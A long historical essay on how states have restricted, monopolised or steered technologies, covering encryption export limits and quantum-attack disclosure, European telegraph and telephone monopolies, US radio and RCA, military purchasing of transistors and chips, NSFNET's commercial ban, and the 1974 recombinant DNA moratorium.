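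Vermeer's main reservation is that motivated users could still get strong encryption, and they may have been the people the NSA most wanted to monitor. The delay still had some value, because even careful targets have to communicate with less careful people. But outsiders can't judge how much the intelligence was worth, since the NSA keeps it secret.

The NSA benefited from the delay, but the export limits left other people with weak ciphers. Designers had built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these remained after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use the weak keys of the 1990s. Vermeer reports that export-grade encryption also contributed to flaws discovered in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

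### Should researchers publish quantum attacks?

The dispute over secrecy returned in 2025 and 2026, this time about methods for breaking encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break both RSA and a widely used alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. No quantum computer is large enough yet, but researchers publish estimates of the size required. These estimates help defenders decide how quickly to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

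In late 2025 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, compared these estimates to a calculation from 1940 in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, had worked out how little uranium-235 a bomb would need and told only the authorities. Aaronson predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing their estimates, and said they might already have stopped.

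Google's researchers published an estimate of the quantum computer needed to break a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, but withheld the method. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could do it in minutes. This was almost twenty times fewer qubits than earlier estimates. They argued that it was now prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, but that defenders still needed trustworthy estimates. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, but replacing the cryptography in so many systems takes much longer than an ordinary fix.

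To support their numbers, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the information behind it. In 1987 the American government briefly put a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues for an invention based on this technique, rescinding the order after learning that they had already presented the work publicly. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said Google had consulted the American government about its disclosure, and they urged other teams to follow the same approach.

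*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a valid-looking proof of a nonexistent attack that was better than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

The secret lasted about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recounts how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers and published a method that needs similar computing resources. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. He now favours open publication because he thinks that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals can also learn from a proof whom to threaten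 for the details. Schrottenloher's success is weaker evidence for independent rediscovery than the history of RSA, since he had the team's papers and knew what result to look for.

In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson reports that Nadia Heninger told him cryptographers had debated for decades whether to publish attacks, and had come to strongly favour publishing them, often after a 90-day wait. This moved him towards her view. He acknowledged that hackers might one day run published attacks on quantum computers rented over the internet, but thought this risk had to be weighed against the value of a clear public warning. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he doubted that Google's decision to withhold its method would help much.

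The argument for openness seems stronger while no machine exists that can run the method. Secrecy would help only if it lasted until defenders had replaced their systems, and Google's target for doing so is 2029.

Partial secrecy can also cause confusion. In mid-November 2026 the AI company Anthropic privately sent cryptographers a 283-page paper describing a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic* describes how this led to a rumour that Anthropic had broken RSA. Anthropic then published its findings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than known attacks, but that others were likely to improve the method.

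A different set of discoveries remains undisclosed. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The NSA, which had once tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

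## How did states claim the telegraph, the telephone and radio?

Most European governments claimed a monopoly on the telegraph in the nineteenth century and later extended it to the telephone and radio. They kept these monopolies for generations without hiding how the technology worked. Unlike a cipher, which anyone with a computer can run, a telegraph network needed stations or wires across the country.

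### The French law of 1837

In 1794 the French state opened a telegraph that used no electricity. At each station, an operator set large movable arms in positions that stood for code signs. The operator at the next station, five to ten kilometres away, copied each sign to pass the message on. According to Hauber's study of the system in Lyon, *Komplott und Kommunikation*, a message from Paris could reach the city in a few hours, while the post took three days. Anyone could watch the arms move, but only the telegraph directors in the main cities had the codebook, and only senior officials could send messages.

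No law gave the French state a monopoly on the telegraph, and by the 1830s private individuals were taking advantage of this. A businessman, Alexandre Ferrier, tried to open his own line between Paris and Rouen. According to France's postal museum, the Musée de La Poste, bankers bribed operators on the Paris–Bordeaux line between 1834 and 1836 to pass on messages that helped them speculate on the stock exchange. The government had no law under which to punish them.

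Adrien de Gasparin, the French interior minister, proposed a state monopoly on the telegraph in January 1837, mainly because of the danger of revolution. He told the deputies that recent uprisings had failed partly because the rebels had no long-distance communications of their own. Gasparin had been the prefect at Lyon in April 1834, when silk workers took control of the city. They had destroyed the telegraph station there, and Hauber thinks they could hardly have used it for technical reasons. The danger was therefore mostly hypothetical, but no deputy challenged him on it, and both chambers passed the bill with few votes against.

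A French law that took effect on 6 May 1837 made it a crime to send signals from one place to another without authorisation, by telegraph machine or "by any other means". Offenders faced between a month and a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. Read literally, the law covered signalling to a neighbour with a lantern. It also covered the electric telegraph, which William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented in London the following month. When Samuel Morse offered in 1838 to build an electric line along the railway from Paris to Saint-Germain, the French government refused because it did not want private companies to build telegraphs.

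The French state was slow to develop the telegraph after reserving it for itself. It opened its first electric line in 1845, using an instrument whose needles imitated the arms of the old semaphore so that operators could keep the code they knew. It switched to Morse's system in the 1850s. The public could not send telegrams until 1851, several years after British companies had begun to sell them. Twenty words then cost three francs plus a charge for distance, but from 1862 they cost two francs to anywhere in the country.

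Traffic grew quickly once the network was open. Hugo Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907) reports that it grew by an average of 25 percent a year in France between 1855 and 1866, compared with 16 percent in Britain, though France started with far fewer messages. The French monopoly lasted into the 1990s.

### Britain buys an industry

Britain let private companies build the electric telegraph and bought them out about thirty years later. The largest company, the Electric and International, carried 99,216 messages in 1851 and nearly three million in 1865, while its average receipt per message fell by four-fifths. Chambers of commerce still complained that the service was expensive, inaccurate and missing from many towns, and newspapers resented the companies' control over the supply of news. One company had started in 1860, aiming to charge a flat shilling for twenty words, a plan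 that BT's *Private telegraph companies* traces to the penny post. In 1865 the companies abolished the flat shilling rate between the leading cities, and the campaign for state purchase grew stronger.

Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, wrote the report the government relied on. He pointed out that people in Belgium, where the state ran the telegraph, sent one telegram for every 37 letters, while people in Britain sent one for every 121. Meyer, an American economist who opposed state ownership, noticed that the British also wrote five times as many letters per person. The gap in telegrams per person was much smaller, with Belgium sending one for every 4.25 inhabitants and Britain one for every 5.3.

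The government first offered the companies the money they had invested, plus allowances for future profits and for the compulsory sale. It then offered the highest recent price of their shares, with a similar allowance. The companies refused both offers and accepted twenty times their net profit for the year ending in June 1868. The Electric received £2.9 million on a capital of £1.2 million.

Scudamore defended the price of twenty times annual profit by pointing to the companies' growth. If profits rose by 10 percent a year, a government that waited a year and paid nineteen times profit would pay 19 × 1.1 = 20.9 times current profits. George Goschen, a banker and MP, replied that a business earning 15 percent on its capital would attract competitors, so it was not worth twenty times its annual profit. Investors had apparently been cautious too, since shares in the Electric had not risen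 above fourteen times the annual dividend. The profits were also somewhat inflated, because the companies had cut maintenance and stopped expanding once the debate over nationalisation began.

The problem Goschen raised in his other objection cost the state more. Most of the telegraph poles stood on railway land, under leases with an average of nearly 24 years left to run. When the leases ended, the railways could have demanded more rent or started their own telegraph businesses, so the state had to buy out those rights too. Robert Lowe, the Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1869, told the House of Commons that he disclaimed responsibility for the "immense price".

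Meyer gave his sums in dollars, at about five to the pound. Converted back into pounds, the forecasts and results were as follows.

| Item | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total purchase price | £6 million at most | About £8 million |
| Railways' share of the price | £0.7 million | £2.0–2.2 million |
| Rearranging and extending the network | £0.2 million, later £0.3 million | £1.7 million |
| Messages in the first year | 7.5–11.65 million | 9.85 million |
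| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51–56 percent | 92.5 percent on average to 1901 |

Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs* reports a higher figure, £10,948,173, for the stock the government created to compensate the owners. Meyer's accounts suggest that this stock also paid for expanding the network, which would explain most of the difference.

The Act of 1868 authorised the purchase. ITU's *La législation télégraphique*, an 1873 article, attributes the monopoly to the Act of 1869. Scudamore had said in 1868 that the state should not have a monopoly, but a year later he argued that without one, rivals would take the profitable traffic between large cities and leave the Post Office with the rural lines. The companies had used the same argument when they asked to merge.

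The Post Office charged a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country, and the number of messages rose from under 7 million in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80. Technical progress continued, from one message at a time on a wire in 1870 to six on some systems by 1895. But the telegraph lost money, partly because Parliament cut the minimum charge to sixpence against the government's wishes and raised wages under pressure from telegraph employees, who could vote. A 1902 parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand lists two other causes of the losses: very low rates for newspapers and the free telegrams the railways had obtained when the state bought the telegraphs.

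By 1906 taxpayers had paid about £4.5 million in interest that the telegraphs had not earned enough to cover. The economist Stanley Jevons, who had supported nationalisation, complained that men had telegraphed for a clean pocket handkerchief. Another New Zealand paper, from 1908 and also at the National Library of New Zealand, treats the same history as a success because lower prices brought far more people to the service. Meyer, who was warning Americans against municipal ownership, gives this benefit too little weight. But his figures do show that the purchase price was not the main problem. From 1892 the telegraphs did not cover their running costs, so they would have lost money even if the state had got the companies for nothing.

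### How a telephone became a telegraph

In 1879 companies using Alexander Graham Bell's and Thomas Edison's telephones began opening exchanges in London. The Post Office claimed the companies were infringing its monopoly and took the Edison company to court. The 1869 Act's definition of a telegraph included any apparatus for transmitting "messages or other communications by means of electric signals", as quoted in the case digest *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*.

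The company argued that Parliament could not have meant to cover an invention that did not yet exist. Its supporters also said that a telephone was a different kind of instrument from a telegraph. In *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, Thomson, the leading British authority on electricity, swore that he had not had telephones in mind when he wrote a very general definition of a telegraph for an encyclopaedia.

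In December 1880 the court concluded that "the telephone is a telegraph", words a minister later read out in the House of Commons (Hansard records the exchange). Mr Justice Stephen reasoned that if the telephone were just a long speaking tube, sound would take time to travel along it, and more time over a greater distance. There was no such delay, so the instrument must be sending an electric signal and reproducing the sound at the other end. Stephen accepted that Parliament had not been thinking of telephones, but held that it had used language "embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He also considered the earlier Telegraph Act of 1863, which let companies open streets and put up posts. He thought it would be absurd if those powers depended on which instrument a company attached to its wires.

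The definition covered later inventions because it described what the apparatus did, not how it was built. The Spectator noted that week that the statute's wording would extend to electric signalling without a wire, if that were possible. It also reported fears that inventors would lose their reward, but expected the Post Office to pay them fairly. Inventors needed official permission. Hansard records that in 1888 an MP asked why the owners of a new device called the Writing Telegraph could not get a licence on the same terms as other companies. English courts have continued to use Stephen's reasoning. In 2002 the Court of Appeal applied it in deciding that a cloned cell could be an embryo under a law that had assumed fertilisation.

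In a text reproduced by unionisme.be, the Belgian government said that every government with a telegraph monopoly had also claimed the telephone.

The British Post Office had won the right to run the whole telephone business, but it left most of the work to licensed companies, which paid it a royalty, and built some lines itself. By 1910 the state had agreed to take over the largest company, the National Telephone Company, from 1 January 1912 at a price set by arbitration (Hansard, 1910). The arbitrators awarded about £12.5 million. A court had given the state the legal monopoly thirty-one years earlier, but the state still had to pay for a second industry because private owners had the exchanges and the customers by 1912. The telephone also spread slowly. In 1914 the United States, where private companies ran the system, had nearly ten telephones for every hundred people, while Britain had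 fewer than two and France fewer than one.

### Britain licenses radio before broadcasting

Guglielmo Marconi's company was selling wireless telegraphy to ships by 1900. Stephen's reading of the law was broad enough to include wireless, but it was unclear whether the Telegraph Acts covered ships and messages sent abroad. Marconi's company also got round the Post Office by hiring out its equipment and operators instead of charging for each message. The government wanted to protect naval communications, prevent stations from interfering with each other and be able to carry out international agreements.

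The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 made it an offence to install or use wireless apparatus in Britain, or on a British ship, without a licence from the Postmaster General. It entitled experimenters to a royalty-free licence, though the Postmaster General could set conditions. Parliament passed it as a temporary law and kept renewing it until 1949.

The Act was meant for messages between one station and another. But the requirement applied to all wireless apparatus, including receivers, so it also gave the Post Office control of broadcasting when that began in 1920. The Post Office stopped Marconi's experimental broadcasts that autumn after complaints of interference, and did not allow regular ones until 1922. By the end of that year the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations.

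The Post Office wanted to avoid the confusion that overlapping signals had caused in America, so it persuaded the manufacturers to form a single British Broadcasting Company, which became a public corporation in 1927. A licence cost listeners ten shillings a year until 1946. About two million households had licences by 1927 and about nine million by 1939. Britain got broadcasting later than the United States and with much less variety, but the delay was short and the service reached most of the population.

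### The US Navy and the creation of RCA

The United States licensed radio stations from 1912, under a law that also let the President take them over in wartime. President Wilson used this power in April 1917. The Navy ran the commercial stations it needed and closed others, and the government ordered amateurs off the air.

Naval control helped manufacturers get past a patent deadlock. Different companies owned patents on parts of the vacuum tube, which amplified radio signals, so nobody could legally make the best version. The Navy told its suppliers to use whatever patents they needed and promised to protect them from lawsuits. The suppliers were soon making reliable tubes in large numbers.

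In 1918 the Navy bought many of the coastal stations it was operating, then asked Congress to make its control permanent. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, argued that interference made radio a natural monopoly. American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, opposed the bill, and so did thousands of amateurs who wanted to resume their hobby. With the war over, few congressmen wanted the government to own another industry, and the House committee shelved the bill in January 1919.

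The Navy then tried to influence who owned the industry. General Electric was negotiating to sell British Marconi its Alexanderson alternator, probably the best long-distance transmitter available. Naval officers feared that Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, would dominate radio too, and in April 1919 they persuaded General Electric not to sell. That October General Electric instead set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over British Marconi's subsidiary, American Marconi. The subsidiary had little choice, since the Navy still held its stations and it could not buy the alternator. RCA's rules limited foreigners to a fifth of its stock and let a government representative attend board meetings.

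RCA and its partners agreed to share their patents, as their engineers had done under naval protection. They expected to make money from sending messages across the oceans and did not foresee broadcasting. By 1930, 40 percent of American households had a radio. That year the government sued RCA and its partners for restraining competition, and in 1932 it made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares in RCA, which the government had helped to create.

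### Why the monopolies held without secrecy

One explanation is that governments could see the networks. A private optical line from Paris to Rouen would have needed a dozen or more stations, each visible from the next. Electric wires ran beside railways and over streets, where a company needed permission to put up poles. A radio transmitter is easier to hide, but using it reveals its position. A receiver is much harder to find, and many British listeners in the 1920s did not pay for a licence. This difference suggests that visibility mattered, but it only helped officials find out who was running a network. The bankers' messages on the Bordeaux line went undetected for two years, even though they passed in full view of the countryside.

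The other explanation, that an existing postal monopoly could absorb the new service, fits Britain well. The Post Office had a branch in almost every town, a minister in Parliament and a monopoly of letters that the public already accepted. Scudamore based his estimates on using its buildings and staff. The explanation fits France less well, because the Interior Ministry ran the telegraph there and the government did not combine it with the post until the late 1870s.

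Visible wires and an existing postal monopoly made a state telegraph monopoly easier to enforce, but not every government wanted one. The United States had both and left the telegraph to private companies. Its Post Office ran Morse's first line, between Washington and Baltimore, in the 1840s, but Congress declined to pay for a national system.

People also had little reason to break the British monopoly, because anyone with a shilling could send a telegram and a company with a better instrument could usually apply for a licence. By contrast, the French bankers bribed operators when the network was closed to the public.

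These governments did not need secrecy, mainly because they needed control only within their own borders. A telegraph company in Belgium did not harm the French monopoly, whereas a foreign bomb programme would have defeated much of the purpose of the American atomic monopoly of 1946. Long-distance radio was the exception, because a foreign company could own one end of the link. It was also the field in which the US Navy tried hardest to keep a piece of equipment out of foreign hands.

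## Can a government steer a technology by paying for it?

A government that is the first or only customer for a new technology can steer it without forbidding anything. It writes the specifications, chooses which companies get the orders, and can attach conditions to its money, such as limits on what the companies publish. The companies build factories and train engineers to fill those orders, and later customers often buy what the factories can already make. The Manhattan Project's contractors worked under this kind of arrangement, but Congress then closed their field to private owners. In microelectronics and computer networking, companies could refuse the government's money and look for other customers, so the government's influence depended on how many other customers there were.

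### Why the military did not classify the transistor

The transistor is a small piece of semiconductor material, such as silicon, that can amplify an electric current or switch it on and off. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. AT&T paid for the work. In *Anteing Up*, a study of the government's role in microelectronics, Slomovic (1988) found no evidence that military demand had prompted the research, since the telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the cost.

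Bell Labs showed the transistor to officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force on 23 June 1948 and to the press a week later, according to Burgess (2009). Brattain explained in an interview (AIP, *Walter Brattain*, 1974) that the company had avoided asking whether the invention should be secret, because it expected that officers who had to answer would find it safer to say yes. Instead, Bell Labs told them when it would announce the transistor and left it to them to object.

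Some officers wanted to keep the transistor secret, at least until someone understood better what it could do. But none of the services raised the matter with Bell Labs, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). The only complication Brattain remembered was that the military thought one of its own laboratories had a similar device and wanted to join the announcement, until William Shockley, who led the Bell Labs group, visited and showed that the laboratory had no such device.

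Slomovic argues that Bell Labs could handle the matter this way only because it had taken no government money for the research. A military contract would probably have given the services a say over publication. They had little other legal power over it, because the born-secret doctrine covered only nuclear information and Congress did not pass the Invention Secrecy Act until 1951. Secrecy might not have lasted long in any case, because physicists at Purdue University were working on the same effects. Early in 1948 one of them suggested to Brattain an experiment that Brattain and Bardeen had already done.

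The military became a sponsor and customer instead. It moved to give Bell Labs a development contract within weeks of the demonstration. AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, began selling licences to make transistors in 1951, and Bell Labs held two meetings to teach the licensees. IEEE-USA InSight describes the second, in April 1952, as covering manufacturing techniques. Officials at first classified the meeting's proceedings, but engineers could later buy them as a two-volume set they called "Mother Bell's Cookbook", according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*.

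### The 1956 decree on AT&T's patents

In 1949, while the armed services were paying AT&T to develop the transistor, the Justice Department sued to separate the company from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Western Electric for weapons work, opposed the separation.

The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, free to almost any American company that applied, and its future patents at reasonable rates. The decree also confined AT&T to regulated communications and government work, so the company that had invented the transistor could not sell it on the open market.

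The 1956 decree made patents free to use so that more private companies could enter a field. Congress had done nearly the opposite with atomic energy in the 1946 Act, which abolished patents to keep that field under state control.

The decree removed a cost and a powerful competitor, but it did not create the transistor industry. Companies had been buying licences for almost five years, and Texas Instruments had been selling silicon transistors since 1954. Experts were also leaving Bell Labs. Texas Instruments recruited Gordon Teal, who had worked out how to grow the pure crystals good transistors needed. Shockley left to start his own company in California, and in 1957 eight of his employees left to found Fairchild Semiconductor.

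### Who bought the first chips?

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. In the 1950s the armed services spent heavily on making electronics smaller, and each backed a different method. The Army spent $26 million on a method that packed separate components into small modules. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government funding, though his company had military customers in mind. The following year Robert Noyce of Fairchild designed a version that factories could mass-produce.

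Private customers were doubtful. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use chips in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the guidance computer for the Apollo moon flights, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile.

Those orders did more for the chip than the research programmes had. High prices for the first units made the business worth entering, and large orders gave companies practice, which they needed because a new chip factory has to throw away much of what it makes. The government paid as work progressed, which reduced companies' risk. It also wanted a second supplier for each part, so companies had to teach competitors how to make their products. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) cites the writer Fred Kaplan's figures for the price of a chip, which fell from $32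 in 1961 to $1.25 in 1971.

Slomovic gives the federal government's purchases for each year. The last column is the difference between the first two amounts.

| Year | All US chip sales ($ million) | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Government share | Sales to others ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
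| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Most histories that print these numbers got them, directly or indirectly, from a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, for example, has the same table, taken from a 1982 book, so it isn't independent confirmation. Tilton took total sales from an industry yearbook and calculated the government's share from Commerce Department data, but he had to estimate the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964, so the famous 100 percent figure is an estimate. The totals look sound, since Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported similar sales of $18 million in 1963 and $40 million in 1964.

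*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) gives a much higher figure, stating that Apollo and Minuteman used over 95 percent of all the chips made in 1965. This can't be right by value if the whole government bought only 72 percent. The share by number of chips was probably even lower, because the military usually paid more for each device than private customers did. The figure seems to come from Noyce's 1964 forecast that military and space customers of every kind would use over 95 percent of that year's chips. Later writers probably applied it to Apollo and Minuteman alone and moved it forward a year.

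FedTech also repeats a television documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60 percent of American chips by the mid-1960s. The Computer History Museum (2017) reports that Apollo used 200,000 chips through 1965, at $20 to $30 each. That comes to $4 million to $6 million, or roughly 3 to 4 percent of the $140 million in total sales from 1962 to 1965. NASA had other projects, but they are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The museum also calls Apollo the largest consumer of chips in those years, which is hard to reconcile with Tilton's totals. Some of these numbers must therefore measure different things.

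### How the government lost its influence over chips

The government's purchases of integrated circuits more than tripled between 1964 and 1968, but sales to everyone else grew more than thirtyfold. Its share of all semiconductor purchases, including separate transistors, was smaller from the start and fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 1965 and 12 percent in 1977.

Military orders also became less attractive. The armed services wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and they wanted the same chip to stay available for as long as a weapon was in use, often many years after civilian customers had moved to better ones. In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one chip, after a Japanese calculator company asked it for a set of chips.

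The Defense Department tried to regain its lead with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which began in 1979 and had cost nearly $1 billion by 1988. This time it strictly limited commercial use of the chips and the methods for making them, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because of these rules. The companies that took part had invested about $300 million of their own and wanted to sell to civilian customers, so they drafted their own proposals for what the rules should allow. IBM combined the new technology with some of its own, which the government could not make it share.

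By 1988 the programme had delivered working chips, but only one military aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving equipment that used them. Intel was about to introduce a chip with more than a million transistors that it had developed without the programme. Slomovic expected that the Defense Department would be unable to keep the technology from spreading for long.

She still considers military influence on the industry largely positive. Chips might have arrived without it, perhaps a few years later, since telephone exchanges and computers needed them too. She doubts that anyone can settle the question, because military chips led to civilian uses and civilian demand helped bring about better chips.

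Government orders had also helped to create incumbents. For about fifteen years the chip companies wanted to sell to the government without interference. When Japanese competitors began to take their customers, the American companies learned to lobby, and in 1986 they secured an agreement that limited Japanese sales of memory chips. American computer makers then struggled to find enough memory.

### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

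The internet began as the ARPANET, a network whose only sponsor was ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The ARPANET connected its first computers in 1969. ARPA also paid for the development of TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data. From January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to use TCP/IP. ARPA had also paid programmers at Berkeley to build it into an operating system that many universities already ran, so those universities could adopt it easily.

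The National Science Foundation (NSF) chose the same protocols for NSFNET, the network it started for universities in the mid-1980s. A university that took NSF money for a connection had to make it available to all qualified users on campus. The foundation also paid for the backbone, the long-distance lines that joined the regional networks, and let those networks use it free if their traffic served research or education.

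The National Science Foundation (NSF) excluded commercial traffic from its backbone network. According to John in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a discussion on an internet history mailing list, the rule from 1988 to mid-1990 limited the backbone to "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990 NSF changed this to supporting research and education among academic institutions. The new wording was only slightly looser, but it let network companies sign up customers without asking each one about its scholarly purpose. NSF also made exceptions. Vint Cerf, who had helped design TCP/IP, recalls in the same discussion that he got permission in 1988 to connect a commercial email service, MCI Mail, and connected it in the summer of 1989.

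The date when NSF lifted the ban is disputed. Press (2015) pointed out in the same discussion that NSF's website gave March 1991, while a copy of the rules from June 1992 still excluded ordinary business. The 1991 change was apparently narrow. Living Internet's *NSFNET* describes it as admitting companies' research arms when they took part in open scholarly communication. The 1992 rules (NSFNET, 1992) contain the same phrase, followed by "Use for other purposes is not acceptable." Later in 1992, Congress allowed NSF to support networks that also carried other traffic.

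The ban helped create a private industry. Companies that wanted to sell internet access to businesses could not rely on the free backbone, so they built or leased their own lines. Three of them formed the Commercial Internet Exchange to pass traffic between their networks without using NSF's.

NSF then planned its withdrawal. It published a draft for comment in 1992 and asked for bids in May 1993. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), by Merit, which ran the backbone, lists the contracts NSF awarded early in 1994. Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore would provide access points where private networks could meet. Merit and a University of Southern California institute would keep track of the routes between them, and MCI would build a faster network for research. NSF retired the old backbone at the end of April 1995.

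The government's lasting influence was on the protocols. No company owned TCP/IP, so anyone could build equipment for it without paying a royalty, and by 1995 so many networks used it that a newcomer had little reason to choose anything else. From 1990 the government required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, a rival set of protocols that many governments then favoured. But most users stayed with TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

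After the handover, NSF no longer decided who could use the main network or for what purpose, and private companies set the prices. The government kept one unusually important contract, for coordinating domain names and internet addresses, until 2016.

### What purchase can and cannot do

Government purchases can produce results that a prohibition could not, such as a cheap, reliable chip in 1965 or hundreds of universities using the same protocols. The Navy's orders for submarine reactors also shaped the design of civilian nuclear power stations. A government doesn't have to prove that a technology is dangerous before buying it, and buying provokes little opposition because nobody has to give anything up. In the decision model, this keeps the lost benefit small.

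But control is less likely to work as the government's share of the market falls. In 1963 a chip company that rejected the government's conditions had almost no one else to sell to, whereas by 1980 it could do without military customers. The orders that give a government influence also reduce its share over time, because they lower the price and attract other customers. A government that wants to slow a technology down can therefore do little through purchasing except decline to pay.

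A prohibition can apply even to people who don't want the government's money. Bell Labs could plan its own announcement in 1948 because it had no government contract to lose, but a private company that made plutonium that year would have committed a crime, no matter who had paid for the work.

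## Can dangerous research be halted before there is a market?

A government that slows a technology by refusing to fund it affects only the researchers who want its money. A moratorium can also affect researchers who don't, because they may observe it no matter who funds them. The best-known example began in 1974, when biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments nearly two years before the first company formed to exploit the technique.

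### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues found a simple way to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria, which would soon allow many more laboratories to do such work.

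The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a small committee on the risks. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists also asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

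The letter had no legal force. Vermeer quotes Berg's later claim that the pause was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". Berg had organised the pause, so he was not a neutral witness, but there is no well-known violation. The request was also fairly easy to accept. Few laboratories could do the experiments yet, the signatories had promised an international meeting to reconsider the pause, and researchers could work on something else in the meantime.

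About 140 people came to that meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were scientists, but the organisers also invited lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. At about the same time, their government was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, and the delegates could not promise that military laboratories would take the same precautions.

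### Rules for grant-holders

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Type of laboratory |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory following standard practice |
| P2 | An ordinary laboratory, closed to the public during experiments |
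| P3 | A laboratory with controlled entry, safety cabinets and air pressure that keeps microbes in |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers and treatment of all waste |

Three further levels, the biological ones, concerned the bacteria. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. NIH assigned each permitted experiment a physical and a biological level. It prohibited some experiments, including any that released altered organisms into the environment.

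A university scientist who broke the guidelines could lose NIH funding, but a company that took no federal money had no legal duty to follow them. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. The company planned to sell proteins made by engineered bacteria.

The rules hindered some scientists more than others in the race to make human insulin. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert used human DNA, which required P4 containment, so in 1978 the team took its experiment to a British defence laboratory, where it failed because the samples were contaminated. That September, Genentech and its partners announced that bacteria had made human insulin. They had used DNA they assembled chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently. Genentech said it was following the guidelines voluntarily,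 so its choice of method probably helped it more than its legal exemption did.

By then scientists had become less worried. Infectious disease specialists met in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH exempted many experiments from its rules at the end of 1978 and relaxed them further over the next few years, until researchers could do most of the work in ordinary laboratories. In 1980 it also created a voluntary procedure for companies to submit their plans for review. American regulators approved Genentech's insulin for sale in 1982.

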